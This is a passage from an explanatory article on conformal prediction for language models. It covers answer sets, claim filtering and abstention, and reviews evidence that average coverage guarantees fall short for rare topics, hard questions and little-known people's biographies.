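# How conformal guarantees for language models undercover rare topics and hard questions: the evidence

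## What a conformal guarantee says about a language model's answers

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's confidence scores into a guarantee about how often its output is correct. The user picks a target level, say 90%, and supplies some labelled examples, which the method uses to compute a cutoff on the scores. Output built with that cutoff is correct at least 90% of the time, averaged over the kind of inputs the examples came from. In their textbook draft *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) trace the idea to papers by Gammerman, Vovk and others from 1998 and 1999. The "split" version, which needs less computation and is used in nearly all work on language models, dates from 2002.

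Conformal prediction is attractive for language models (programs that generate text word by word, and that state falsehoods as fluently as facts) because it needs only the model's answers and scores, not a theory of how the model works. Its weakness is that the guarantee holds only on average. A system can meet a 90% guarantee over a whole mix of prompts and still fall short of 90% on one part, such as questions about obscure people. Researchers who split their test prompts into groups have found that this is common.

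### The recipe

Split conformal prediction needs a finished model and a score that is high when an answer looks wrong to that model. It also needs a calibration set: n prompts with known correct answers, which played no part in building the model or the score. Then:

1. Compute the score of the correct answer for each of the n calibration prompts.
2. Choose an allowed error rate α. The target level is 1 − α.
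3. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the cutoff. The brackets mean "round up".
4. For a new prompt, output every candidate answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

With 100 calibration prompts and α = 0.1, step 3 gives 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, which rounds up to 91, so the cutoff is the 91st smallest score. This is one place above the obvious choice, the 90th, to compensate for taking the cutoff from a sample.

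The guarantee is that the output contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α. This probability is called the marginal coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if no two scores tie, it equals exactly ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1), which exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n+1). In the example, the coverage is 91/101, or 90.1%. A terrible model gets the same coverage as a good one, but with a much longer list of candidates.

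The proof rests on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration prompts and the new prompt are equally likely to have turned up in any order. Independent draws from one source satisfy this, and so does shuffling one pool of prompts and cutting it in two. Under this assumption, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among all n+1 scores. The chance that it is among the lowest k is therefore k/(n+1), and step 3 picks the smallest k that makes this fraction at least 1 − α.

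That argument applies to any kind of data and to a model of any quality, as long as the mix of prompts stays the same between calibration and deployment. If the calibration prompts are trivia and the deployed model gets medication questions, the new score is no longer equally likely to fall at each rank. The guarantee then no longer applies, though coverage may still reach the promised level.

### Answer sets

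The recipe returns a set of candidates, which suits multiple-choice questions well. *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2023) applied it to LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta, on four-option questions from 16 subjects of the exam benchmark MMLU. They took the probability the model assigned to each letter from A to D, averaged it over ten versions of the prompt, and used one minus that average as the score.

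With a 90% target and a separate cutoff for each subject, the average set size ranged from 2.4 of the four options in marketing to 3.7 in formal logic. Sets that average 3.7 options rule out almost nothing, but they are still valid 90% sets. Even so, a shortened list can be useful. *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) asks the model the question again with only the remaining options.

Free text is harder because there is no list of options to check. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build the set by sampling. The model drafts answers one at a time, and the procedure adds each draft to the set unless the model gives it too low a likelihood or it is too similar to one already there. Sampling stops once a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after 20 drafts.

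That makes three cutoffs instead of one, so a single ranking of scores is no longer enough to set them. Quach and colleagues instead use the calibration data to test, for each combination of cutoffs, the hypothesis that it misses too often. They keep only the combinations for which they can reject that hypothesis. If there are none, the method returns no setting.

In tests on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, the average miss rate stayed at or below the allowed level. However, the definition of a hit varied by task. A trivia answer had to match a reference answer exactly, apart from articles, capitals and punctuation, while a summary passed if its word-overlap score against a human-written one reached 0.35. A conformal guarantee is always about the labels, so a more lenient labelling rule makes the guarantee weaker.

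### Claim filtering

A user who asks for a biography wants one text rather than a set of twenty, so *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies the cutoff to single claims instead of whole answers. The method splits a long answer into claims, gives each one a confidence score, deletes those that miss the cutoff and merges the rest back into prose. The guarantee is a lower bound on the probability that every remaining claim is true.

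In their implementation, GPT-4 wrote the answer, split it into claims and merged the claims that were kept. Their best-performing confidence score came from sampling five more answers to the same prompt and counting how many supported the claim.

The calibration step needs one score per answer, not per claim. Mohri and Hashimoto use the lowest cutoff at which every kept claim is true, and stays true at all higher cutoffs. Take an invented answer about an engineer:

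| Claim | Confidence | True? |
|---|---|---|
| She designed bridges | 0.95 | yes |
| She worked in Norway | 0.80 | yes |
| She was born in 1931 | 0.70 | no |
| She taught in Trondheim | 0.55 | yes |
| She won a national prize | 0.30 | no |

Suppose the filter keeps only claims with confidence above the cutoff. (Mohri and Hashimoto also keep claims exactly at the cutoff, but the strict version gives exact values in a small example.) A cutoff of 0.60 removes the invented prize but leaves the wrong birth year, so the answer still fails. A cutoff of 0.70 also removes the birth year, and every remaining claim is true, though the true claim about Trondheim has been removed too. The answer's score is therefore 0.70, the confidence of its most confident false claim. An answer with no false claims scores zero.

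Now suppose ten calibration answers have these scores, in order:

0, 0.15, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75, 0.90

For a target level of 80%, (10+1) × 0.8 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9, so the cutoff is the ninth smallest score, 0.75. A new answer has five claims, with confidence 0.92, 0.88, 0.78, 0.60 and 0.45, and the filter keeps the first three. The answer counts as a success if all three are true and as a failure otherwise. Over many repetitions of the entire exercise, 9/11 of the answers, about 82%, are successes.

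Raising the target quickly makes the filter delete more claims. At 90%, the cutoff is the tenth smallest score, 0.90, and one claim of the new answer survives. At 95%, the cutoff would be the eleventh smallest of ten scores. Because that score doesn't exist, the cutoff becomes infinite and the filter deletes everything.

Deleting everything always satisfies the guarantee, since an empty answer contains no false claim. One of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, a biography of a Colombian high jumper, shrank to an admission of uncertainty and a suggestion to use a search engine. Similarly, in a multiple-choice question, a set of all four options always contains the correct one. So coverage has to be read alongside a measure of how much of the answer is left or how many options the set includes.

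Their results on that measure were decent. They took the first 50 prompts from each of three datasets and labelled the claims by hand, because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels in earlier work. About a quarter of GPT-4's unfiltered biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% and kept around half the claims. On real Google queries, filtering raised correctness by about 15 points and removed a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, it raised correctness by a similar amount and removed a tenth of the claims.

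They also split each dataset in half at random 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other, and average coverage stayed close to the target. Fifty answers per dataset are enough to check average coverage, but far too few to check it separately for, say, little-known and famous people.

These papers introduced the methods, but their numbers are not the current standard. GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B are several generations old, and newer filters exist, including the one in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026). The rank argument still holds, and the guarantee it gives is still an average.

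### Selective answering

A system can also give one answer or none. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, sampled several answers to each question from Google's Gemini Pro and asked the same model how many of them agreed. The system gives the answer if the agreement reaches a cutoff and otherwise abstains, for instance with "I don't know".

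To set the cutoff, let L be the share of calibration questions that the system answers wrongly. The rule takes the lowest cutoff at which

n/(n+1) × L + 1/(n+1) ≤ α.

With 100 calibration questions and α = 0.1, selective answering allows nine wrong answers on the calibration set. Split conformal prediction uses the 91st smallest score as its cutoff, which also leaves nine scores above it. The two procedures are equivalent if each calibration question's score is the lowest cutoff at which the system does not answer it wrongly. Selective answering is in effect claim filtering for an answer with a single claim.

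The rule bounds the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, including questions on which the system abstains in the total. Suppose a system answers 40 questions out of 100, abstains on the rest, and gets 10 answers wrong. The error rate that the guarantee covers is 10%, but a user who looks only at the answers sees an error rate of 25%. Both numbers are legitimate but easy to confuse. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), which applies risk control to reasoning under a token budget, separates them.

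In a conformal guarantee, "coverage" means how often the promised event occurs, but in much of the literature on abstention it means the share of questions that the system answers. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), for example, reports a model's error "at 80% coverage", meaning its error on the 80% of questions it is most confident about. Calling that share "participation" is less ambiguous.

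Some later work drops the fixed calibration set. In *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025), the system learns when to abstain as questions arrive, and the questions need not be exchangeable. The guarantee is weaker, since violations of the error limit may accumulate, but more slowly than the number of questions.

### What the average is over

The basic guarantee averages over both new prompts and possible draws of the calibration set. But a developer calibrates once and then uses the same cutoff for months, so the relevant coverage is that of the one cutoff, which may be above or below target.

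Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent draws without ties, a cutoff's true coverage exactly follows a Beta distribution centred near the target. In the ten-answer example, coverage averages 82% with a standard deviation of 11 points, and about 15% of such calibration sets would produce a cutoff with true coverage below 70%. With 1,000 calibration prompts and a 90% target, the standard deviation is about one point. Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on 25 answers at a time and found a standard deviation of about 9 points in measured coverage, though some of that is presumably noise from their equally small test sets.

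A stricter form of guarantee addresses this problem. Quach and colleagues guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the chosen cutoffs reach the target level on future prompts. They set δ to 5% in their experiments. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues offer similar variants for abstention. Both approaches require some extra caution, and the problem shrinks with more calibration data.

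Even with unlimited calibration data, the method sets one cutoff for the whole mix of prompts, and the guarantee is an average over that mix. Quach and colleagues state in their appendix that their guarantees need not hold for a particular type of input. Mohri and Hashimoto list the lack of a conditional guarantee first among their method's limitations. If the calibration set spans several tasks or users, they write, "the factuality of any one domain or user may differ significantly" from the target.

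## How a correct average can hide a failing group

Suppose 80% of the prompts a system receives are easy and 20% are hard. After filtering, 5% of the answers to easy prompts and 30% of the answers to hard prompts still contain a false claim. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%, so the system exactly meets a 90% guarantee. But someone who sends only hard prompts gets 70% coverage.

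If the model and the cutoff stay the same but the mix changes to half easy and half hard prompts, the error rate becomes 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%. The error rate for each kind of prompt hasn't changed, but the new prompts are not exchangeable with the calibration prompts, so the guarantee no longer holds.

### How far a group can fall

Marginal coverage is the average of each group's coverage, weighted by its share of the prompts. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the guarantee constrains only this average, so some groups can be below the target as long as others are far enough above it to compensate.

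There is a limit to how far below. Let p be a group's share of the prompts and e its error rate. The group contributes p × e to the overall error rate, and the other groups contribute at least zero. If the overall error rate is at most α, then p × e ≤ α, and so

e ≤ α/p.

For a 90% target, this gives:

| Group's share of prompts | Highest possible error rate | Lowest possible coverage |
|---|---|---|
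| 50% | 20% | 80% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 19.3% | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 1.5% | 100% | 0% |

For the group with a 1.5% share, α/p is 667%, which is no limit. The average gives no protection to any group whose share is α or less. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose forecasts are right for 95% of patients on average but never for patients under 25.

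These are worst cases, which occur only if every other group has no errors. In the opening example, the hard prompts had an error rate of 30%, but it could have been as high as 50%.

When no scores tie, marginal coverage is only just above the target, so if one group is well below the target, others must be above it. In the opening example, the hard prompts are 20 points below with a weight of 0.2, and the easy prompts are 5 points above with a weight of 0.8, so the differences cancel exactly. To give the easy prompts this extra coverage, the filter deletes more of their claims than a 90% target requires.

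A similar limit applies to single prompts. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) shows that, with a coverage target of 1 − α, at least a share 1 − δ of inputs have coverage of 1 − α/δ or more, for any δ. With a 90% target and δ = 20%, at least 80% of prompts have coverage of at least 50%. If the standard deviation of coverage across prompts is known to be 10 points, that minimum rises to 70%. Neither bound identifies the prompts that may fall below it.

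### Confident errors

Hard questions produce more errors and often fall short of the target coverage, but the number of errors doesn't determine whether a group falls short.

Claim filtering fails on an answer only if a false claim has confidence above the cutoff. A group's coverage therefore depends on how many of its answers contain a *confident* false claim. Here is an invented case with two equally large groups and a cutoff of 0.8:

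| Questions about | Answers with any false claim before filtering | Answers with a false claim above 0.8 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax law | 70% | 4% | 96% |
| Local history | 25% | 16% | 84% |

Average coverage is 90%. The model makes many more errors about tax law than about local history, but nearly all of its tax law errors have low confidence, so the filter catches them and the group is overcovered. Most of the flawed answers about local history contain a high-confidence error, which the filter misses, so that group is undercovered. Someone who looked only at the model's raw accuracy would worry about tax law instead.

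Mohri and Hashimoto used a sampling score that rates a claim as confident when the model repeats it in most of its samples. A guess that changes from sample to sample gets a low score, but a misconception that the model repeats every time scores as high as a fact it knows.

Answer sets fail for a related reason, but here the ratings of correct answers matter. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) uses a verifier, a second model that rates answers, to give each sampled answer a loss. The set keeps the answers whose loss is no higher than the cutoff, and it succeeds if it includes the best-rated correct answer. A group falls short if the verifier rates even its best correct answers poorly. If the samples include no correct answer, no cutoff can make the set succeed.

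Ye and colleagues simulated this with 10,000 calibration prompts, 10,000 test prompts and ten bands of difficulty. Harder prompts had fewer correct answers and a different distribution of verifier scores. A single cutoff gave 90.2% coverage overall but 57.4% in the worst band. A cutoff that loosened with difficulty raised coverage in the worst band to 88.7%, while the average set shrank from 16.7 answers to 15.5. Ye and colleagues built the link between difficulty and scores into the simulation, so the results show how the problem can arise but give little evidence of how common it is in real models.

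*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on forecasting Alzheimer's disease, gives the exact condition for a shortfall. In the limit of unlimited data, a group is undercovered exactly when the cutoff it would need if it were the only group is stricter than the shared one. More calibration data therefore doesn't help. The paper's scores measure forecast error, so a stricter cutoff means a wider forecast band. In 90 of the larger patient subgroups, counted across two forecasting models, coverage fell as the ratio of the group's own cutoff to the shared one rose, with a correlation of −0.83.

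If the scores have a similar distribution in every group, the groups need similar cutoffs. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that a single cutoff may then come close to the target coverage in all of them. A better confidence score can therefore shrink a coverage gap between groups without any change to the calibration.

### What no method can guarantee

Ideally, a 90% guarantee would hold for each individual prompt. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that no useful method can provide this without assumptions about the data. Lei and Wasserman had earlier proved a similar result.

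Suppose inputs are so varied that no single one has a positive probability, and a method guarantees 90% coverage for each input, whatever the data source. Then, for any input, the method must include each possible answer, right or wrong, at least 90% of the time. A method that uses no data can do equally well by returning all possible answers with probability 90% and an empty set otherwise.

The proof in Angelopoulos and colleagues' textbook is short:

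1. Pick any input x and any answer y, however absurd.
2. Alter the data source slightly, so that with a tiny probability ε it produces exactly the pair (x, y).
3. Under the altered source, y is the correct answer to x, so the method must include y in its set for x at least 90% of the time.
4. A calibration set of n examples contains the planted pair with probability at most nε. For small enough ε, the method almost never sees any difference between the two sources.
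5. It must therefore include y at least 90% of the time under the original source too.

The proof works for any original source, including very well-behaved ones, so it rules out a method that gives long sets only when the data are awkward.

Some prompts recur. Vovk notes that an input with positive probability is an exception, because a method can calibrate on repetitions of that input alone if there are enough of them. This might work for the most common questions to a customer-service bot, but most prompts to a general chatbot don't recur often enough.

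Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could provide a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, without naming the groups in advance. One crude approach uses the α/p limit in reverse. If the overall error rate is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, no group of that size can have an error rate above 5%. This means setting a 99.5% coverage target for everyone. Their main theorem, which concerns numerical predictions, shows that no method that provides this guarantee can produce substantially narrower intervals on average than this approach.

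By the same arithmetic, a language model filter needs an overall target of 99.85% to protect every group with a share of at least 1.5% at the 90% level. With fewer than 666 calibration prompts, the filter would delete everything. Even with more, it would probably delete most of what users want.

### Separate and fitted cutoffs

Two methods provide guarantees for groups named in advance, and studies of language models usually use them as comparisons. Per-group calibration, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, runs the ordinary recipe separately on each group's calibration examples, so the rank argument holds within each group. The other method, from *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023), replaces the single cutoff with a function of the prompt's features. It fits this function by quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile of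 the scores rather than their mean. The groups may overlap, so a medical question in Welsh can count towards both groups. The guarantee also extends to changes of mix that the chosen features can express, such as the shift from 20% to 50% hard prompts. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) adapts this method to claim filtering and warns that a guarantee that holds only on average may do worst on the most safety-critical prompts.

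Both methods need data from every group. Per-group calibration needs at least nine examples per group for a 90% target and 19 for a 95% target; with fewer, the cutoff is infinite. To avoid infinite forecast bands, Zhong and colleagues used the group's largest available score when a group had too few examples. Coverage in such a group is only n/(n+1), where n is its number of examples. At a 95% target, per-group calibration covered 58% of visits by patients with two copies of a major Alzheimer's risk gene, while the single cutoff had covered 96%.

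With a fitted cutoff, the basic version can cover a group more often than the target. Gibbs and colleagues show that this excess is at most the number of groups / ((n + 1) × the group's share), where n is the number of calibration prompts. With five groups, 1,000 calibration prompts and a 20% share, the limit is about 2.5 percentage points. A randomised version meets the target exactly.

Neither method helps a group that nobody listed and the features don't capture. Both also rely on exchangeability within each group. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026), which tested conformal methods on text classifiers, found frequent and substantial undercoverage in hard or minority classes, such as "unacceptable" in a test of grammatical judgement. Calibrating each class separately reduced these failures but did not eliminate them.

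### Noise

Some or all of a measured shortfall may be due to chance in which prompts ended up in the test set. With 100 test prompts and true coverage of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points, so a measured coverage of 87% is common and 84% will occasionally occur.

Reporting the worst group makes this worse. If five groups each have 100 test prompts and true coverage of exactly 90%, the lowest measured coverage will on average be about 3.5 points below the target. With twenty such groups, it will be nearly 6 points below. So a worst-group coverage of 86% is close to what we would expect from a system with no gap, unless the groups have considerably more than 100 prompts each.

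The opposite mistake is possible too, as Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, demonstrated with simulated data whose true coverage they knew. Each data point had eight features, of which only the first affected how uncertain the outcome was. One collection of prediction sets had 90% coverage everywhere. The other had about 90% on average but was off by 9.8 points at a typical point. They then applied several common measures to 1,500 test points:

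| Measure | Even coverage | Uneven coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest coverage in any group | 88.1% | 86.8% |
| Average absolute distance from target | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Lowest coverage in any slice | 79.0% | 74.0% |

The first two measures used groups that a clustering algorithm had formed from all eight features. These groups mixed well-covered and badly covered points, so the measures barely showed the failure. The third measure searches many slices of the data for the one with the worst coverage. It found a failure in the uneven sets, but also in the sets that had none, because a search over enough slices will always find some with low coverage by chance.

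*Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) describes a remedy for that last problem, which is to choose the worst slice on one part of the test data and measure its coverage on another. Braun and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict which test points the sets will miss. If it does better than always forecasting 90% coverage on data it has not seen, coverage is uneven. In their simulation, this method estimated the average deviation at 9.1 points for the uneven sets and about zero for the even ones. A weak classifier would miss some of the unevenness, so the estimate is best read as a lower bound.

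### Summary numbers and repeated splits

The "average absolute distance" in the table is a popular summary, usually called CovGap. It treats a group at 97% and a group at 83% as equally bad for a 90% target, although only the second falls short. Subtracting group coverage from the target would instead give gaps of −7 and +7 points. Random deviations above and below the target also don't cancel out in CovGap, so five groups of 100 prompts, each with true coverage of 90%, would show an average absolute distance of about 2.4 points by chance.

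A signed average can hide shortfalls because groups above the target offset groups below it. Zhong and colleagues report a mean shortfall of 0.0 points across demographic groups, but patients aged 80 and over were about 5 points short, and some groups with little education were up to 9 points short. Listing every group with its coverage and number of test prompts is more informative.

Many papers, like Mohri and Hashimoto's, average their results over hundreds of random splits of one dataset. This gives a small error bar, but the splits all draw on the same prompts. If a dataset has ten prompts about obscure people, a thousand splits will measure coverage on those ten very precisely, but the standard error for obscure people in general will still be about 9 points. That error depends on the number of distinct prompts in the group, which papers don't always report.

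### Groups that build in the result

The choice of groups can also produce a gap almost by definition. In an extreme case, if a question counted as "hard" whenever the model's final answer was wrong, coverage among hard questions would be zero for any system that gives single answers, however good it was. Braun and colleagues found a milder form of this in their simulation, where a measure that grouped data points by outcome still showed a violation for the perfectly even sets, because extreme outcomes are the ones that fall outside a prediction interval.

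Grouping by the model's own scores has a less obvious effect on the results. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, Ye and colleagues define a prompt's difficulty as the verifier's average loss over its sampled answers, and they split the prompts into five equal groups by difficulty. The cutoff applies to the same verifier's losses. Correct answers to prompts with a high average loss will tend to have high losses too, so a single cutoff is likely to exclude more of them. The grouping also favours the fitted cutoff in the comparison, because that cutoff is a function of the same average loss. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) also measures coverage gaps in bins of the model's confidence.

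Such gaps are real for the prompts concerned, and a developer who can compute the score in advance may well want to know about them. They are weaker evidence that the guarantee fails on questions people would call hard. Testing that requires grouping questions by something other than the model's scores, such as their subject or how many people look up the person they ask about.

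## Biographies of little-known people and of demographic groups

Biographies suit this kind of test well because a short one contains about 25 claims that can be checked against Wikipedia, and public data show how well known each person is. Grouping people by page views also avoids the circularity of grouping them by the model's own scores.

Cherian and colleagues grouped biographies by the number of visits to each person's Wikipedia page. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, reanalysed a sample of the same biographies. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, studied 77 groups defined by attributes such as nationality, gender and the amount of public data about a person. The models that wrote all these biographies are now several generations old.

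### How claims get their labels

Each dataset has more than 8,000 biographies, and labelling every claim by hand would have taken around 200,000 judgements. Both teams automated the labelling with versions of FActScore, a procedure published by Min and colleagues in 2023. A language model splits a biography into single claims, a search tool finds relevant passages in Wikipedia, and a model decides whether the passages support each claim.

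Cherian and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to judge biographies that the same model had written. Liu and Wu used Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, to split the text into claims and judge them, and combined its judgments with estimates from another language model.

"True" in these studies means that the checker found support in Wikipedia. A true claim can fail this check because the article doesn't mention it, which is more likely if the article is short.

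### Coverage by page views

Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo for short biographies of 8,516 people whose names they sampled from Wikipedia. In each of 200 trials, they calibrated on 5,890 biographies and tested on 2,500. A filtered biography counted as a success if it contained at most three false claims.

Because the guarantee now allows up to three false claims per biography, a biography's score is the fourth-highest confidence among its false claims rather than the highest. A filtered biography with only three claims left counts as a success even if all three are wrong.

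One version of Cherian and colleagues' method keeps more of the text by letting the guaranteed probability vary from prompt to prompt. When no false claims were allowed, that probability was seldom above 50%.

They sorted the people into five bands by page views. The last column below applies the α/p limit from the previous section to a 90% target:

| Page views | Share of people | Test biographies per trial | Highest error rate the average permits |
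|---|---|---|---|
| Most | 8.7% | about 220 | 100% |
| High | 30.9% | about 770 | 32% |
| Middle | 39.5% | about 990 | 25% |
| Low | 19.3% | about 480 | 52% |
| Fewest | 1.5% | about 40 | 100% |

The paper plots the error rates for each band of page views but doesn't tabulate them. The caption omits the target level, though related plots use 90%. With a single cutoff, the error rate varies with page views, while a cutoff fitted to the five bands keeps it close to the target in each. The fitted cutoff has to be stricter wherever the single one lets through too many errors, so biographies of people with few page views lose more text. Cherian and colleagues describe this loss but don't quantify it.

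The band with the fewest views contains fewer than 130 people in the entire dataset. At 90% coverage, the standard error for people of this kind is therefore about 2.7 points, and repeating the trial does not reduce it. For the 19.3% band, the standard error is about 0.7 points.

Noh and colleagues do give numbers. They drew 2,000 of the biographies at random, calibrated on 1,500 and tested on 500, and averaged over 30 trials. They allowed no false claims and used three bands of page views instead of five. The table shows coverage in the lowest and highest bands:

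| Target | Single cutoff, fewest views | Single cutoff, most views | Fitted cutoff, fewest views | Fitted cutoff, most views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 85% | 79% | 81% |
| 90% | 87% | 91% | 88% | 92% |
| 95% | 94% | 95% | 92% | 95% |

With a single cutoff and an 80% target, coverage was 74% for the least-viewed people, 84% for the middle band and 85% for the most-viewed people. If each band contains a third of the 2,000 people, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 6-point shortfall for the least-viewed people. Their shortfall was 3 points at the 90% target and 1 point at 95%, and the 1-point shortfall is easier to attribute to chance.

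The shrinking gap offers limited reassurance because the permitted error rate shrinks too. The failure rate for the least-viewed people was 26% where the target permitted 20%, 13% where it permitted 10%, and 6% where it permitted 5%. In relative terms, these rates exceeded the limit by 30%, 30% and 20%, though the last figure is very rough because the rates are rounded to whole percentage points.

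Grouping the same biographies by a risk index showed no gap. Noh and colleagues computed the index from the text. It rises with length, lists, numbers and words such as "always", and falls with phrases such as "according to". At the 80% target, the single cutoff had 81% coverage in all three risk bands. A developer who checked only those bands would have concluded that the cutoff worked equally well for all the biographies.

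The fitted cutoff nearly closed the gap at the 80% target but did less well at higher targets. At 95%, it covered the least-viewed people less often than the single cutoff did, partly because its coverage across all people was only 93%. Noh and colleagues argue that the linear functions used to fit the cutoff can't capture some groupings.

### What is left of the biographies

In Noh and colleagues' experiment, the single cutoff met its target by deleting almost every claim. It kept 2% of claims at the 80% target and 1% at the 90% target. The biographies average 27 claims, so keeping 1% leaves about a quarter of a claim per person, and most biographies must have ended up empty.

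An empty biography counts as a success, so every failure is a biography with some text left. Among the least-viewed people, at the 80% target, the filter kept 3% of claims, or about 0.8 per person. If their biographies are of roughly average length, at most 80% of them had any text left. Since 26% of all their biographies failed, about a third or more of those with text left contained a false claim.

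Mohri and Hashimoto's filter kept around half the claims in GPT-4's biographies at about 80% correctness. The results aren't directly comparable, because GPT-3.5-Turbo is a weaker model and the labels come from a different process. Noh and colleagues also blame the scoring rule. A biography's score is set by its most confident false claim, so a single false claim rated too confidently among 27 can raise the score, and many such biographies raise the cutoff for all of them.

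Their own method calibrates each band separately, combines confidence ratings from three newer open models, and uses a score that takes several claims into account. It shows what equal coverage can cost little-known people:

| Target | Claims kept, fewest views | Claims kept, middle | Claims kept, most views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 36% | 46% | 51% |
| 95% | 11% | 12% | 12% |

At the 80% target, people with few page views got considerably less text than famous people. At 95%, everyone got very little. The fitted cutoff showed a smaller difference at the 80% target, keeping 18% of claims for the least-viewed people and 20% for the most-viewed. Both methods kept far more claims in every page-view band than the single cutoff did, so a developer who switched from the single cutoff to either one would not have to shorten anyone's biography. But the improvement comes with other changes to the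 method, so it doesn't show that separate cutoffs have no drawbacks.

Noh and colleagues also ran the version of Cherian and colleagues' method in which the promised probability varies. They set this version to keep about as much text as their own method does at a 90% target. It kept 26% of claims, and 72% of biographies contained no false claim. Coverage differed little with popularity, at 71% for the least-viewed people and 74% for the most-viewed, but the guarantee was weak for everyone.

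### Seventy-seven overlapping groups

Liu and Wu took 8,541 names of people whom users might plausibly ask about from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries paired with Wikipedia articles. They had Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B write a biography of each person. They tried three confidence scores: agreement with four more sampled biographies, the probability that the model assigns to "true" when asked about a claim, and the model's own rating from 1 to 5. They split the people 80–20 into calibration and test sets ten times, with about 1,700 test biographies per split.

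The groups come from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts about the subjects of Wikipedia articles. Liu and Wu used five attributes: the number of properties that Wikidata lists for a person, nationality, sex or gender, whether the person has a sport listed, and whether they have an entry in the film database IMDb. Each value of an attribute forms a group, as does each pair of values, such as women from North America. Excluding groups with less than 5% of the test set left 77.

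Coverage across all people was almost exactly on target, but within groups the mean absolute error reached about 10 points in some settings. Like CovGap, this measure ignores the direction of an error, so it shows that coverage is uneven but not which groups fall short or how far below target the worst one is.

The 77 errors are even harder to interpret because the groups overlap, so the errors are far from separate findings. Each person belongs to up to 15 groups, one for each attribute and one for each pair of attributes. If a cutoff is too lenient for people with few Wikidata properties, the same error shows up again in smaller groups, such as women with few properties and Europeans with few properties.

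Part of the mean absolute error is also due to chance. For a group with perfect coverage, the expected absolute error is about 0.8 standard errors. With 1,708 test biographies, this gives:

| Group's share of the test set | People | Expected error at a 90% target | Expected error at a 50% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85 | 2.6 points | 4.3 points |
| 10% | 171 | 1.8 points | 3.1 points |
| 20% | 342 | 1.3 points | 2.2 points |
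| 50% | 854 | 0.8 points | 1.4 points |

Averaging over ten splits doesn't reduce these values if the absolute error is taken within each split first. Most of the 77 groups are pairs, so they are probably fairly small. This suggests that noise alone would produce an error of 1 to 2 points at the 90% target.

A mean error of 10 points is far above that, so chance can't explain it. But 10 points is the highest value across two models, three confidence scores and all targets from 50% to 90%. Liu and Wu note that guarantees below about 80% are often too weak to be useful.

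At the 90% target, with the sampling score, the errors were much smaller. Liu and Wu list the five groups for which a group-aware method improved most on the single cutoff. With the single cutoff, these groups were off by an average of 3.3 points for Llama and 3.6 points for Mistral. The group-aware method reduced this to 1.8 and 2.1 points, which is close to the noise floor, so there was little left to correct. The original errors were only modestly above the noise floor, and picking the most improved groups favours those whose original errors were inflated by chance.

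The group-aware cutoff had little effect on how many claims or biographies survived overall, though in some cases it kept more. For Merritt Butrick, the single cutoff removed everything Llama had written, while the group-aware cutoff kept two claims, including that he was an American actor.

Liu and Wu repeated the experiment with the 683 people from the original FActScore study, but the group-aware methods didn't help. The test set had only 137 biographies, so a group making up 5% of them would have about seven people, and a single failure would change its coverage by 14 percentage points. Liu and Wu attribute the negative result to the size of the dataset, which seems right.

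### Obscurity, gender and nationality

The number of Wikidata properties a person has is the attribute that comes closest to measuring obscurity. Liu and Wu use it as a proxy for how much information about the person is available online. Their lowest band covers people with fewer than 25 properties, and their highest covers those with 100 or more.

It was also the attribute most clearly connected with coverage errors, though how clearly depended on the cutoff rule. Besides the single cutoff, Liu and Wu tested a quantile regression that sets a cutoff for each biography from the confidence scores of its claims. At the 90% target, this rule's coverage for people with few properties was off by 5.6 points in Llama's biographies and 6.6 points in Mistral's. By chance, coverage for even the smallest permitted group would be off by only about 2.6 points. Adding the group attributes to the regression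 reduced the errors to 1.7 and 1.2 points.

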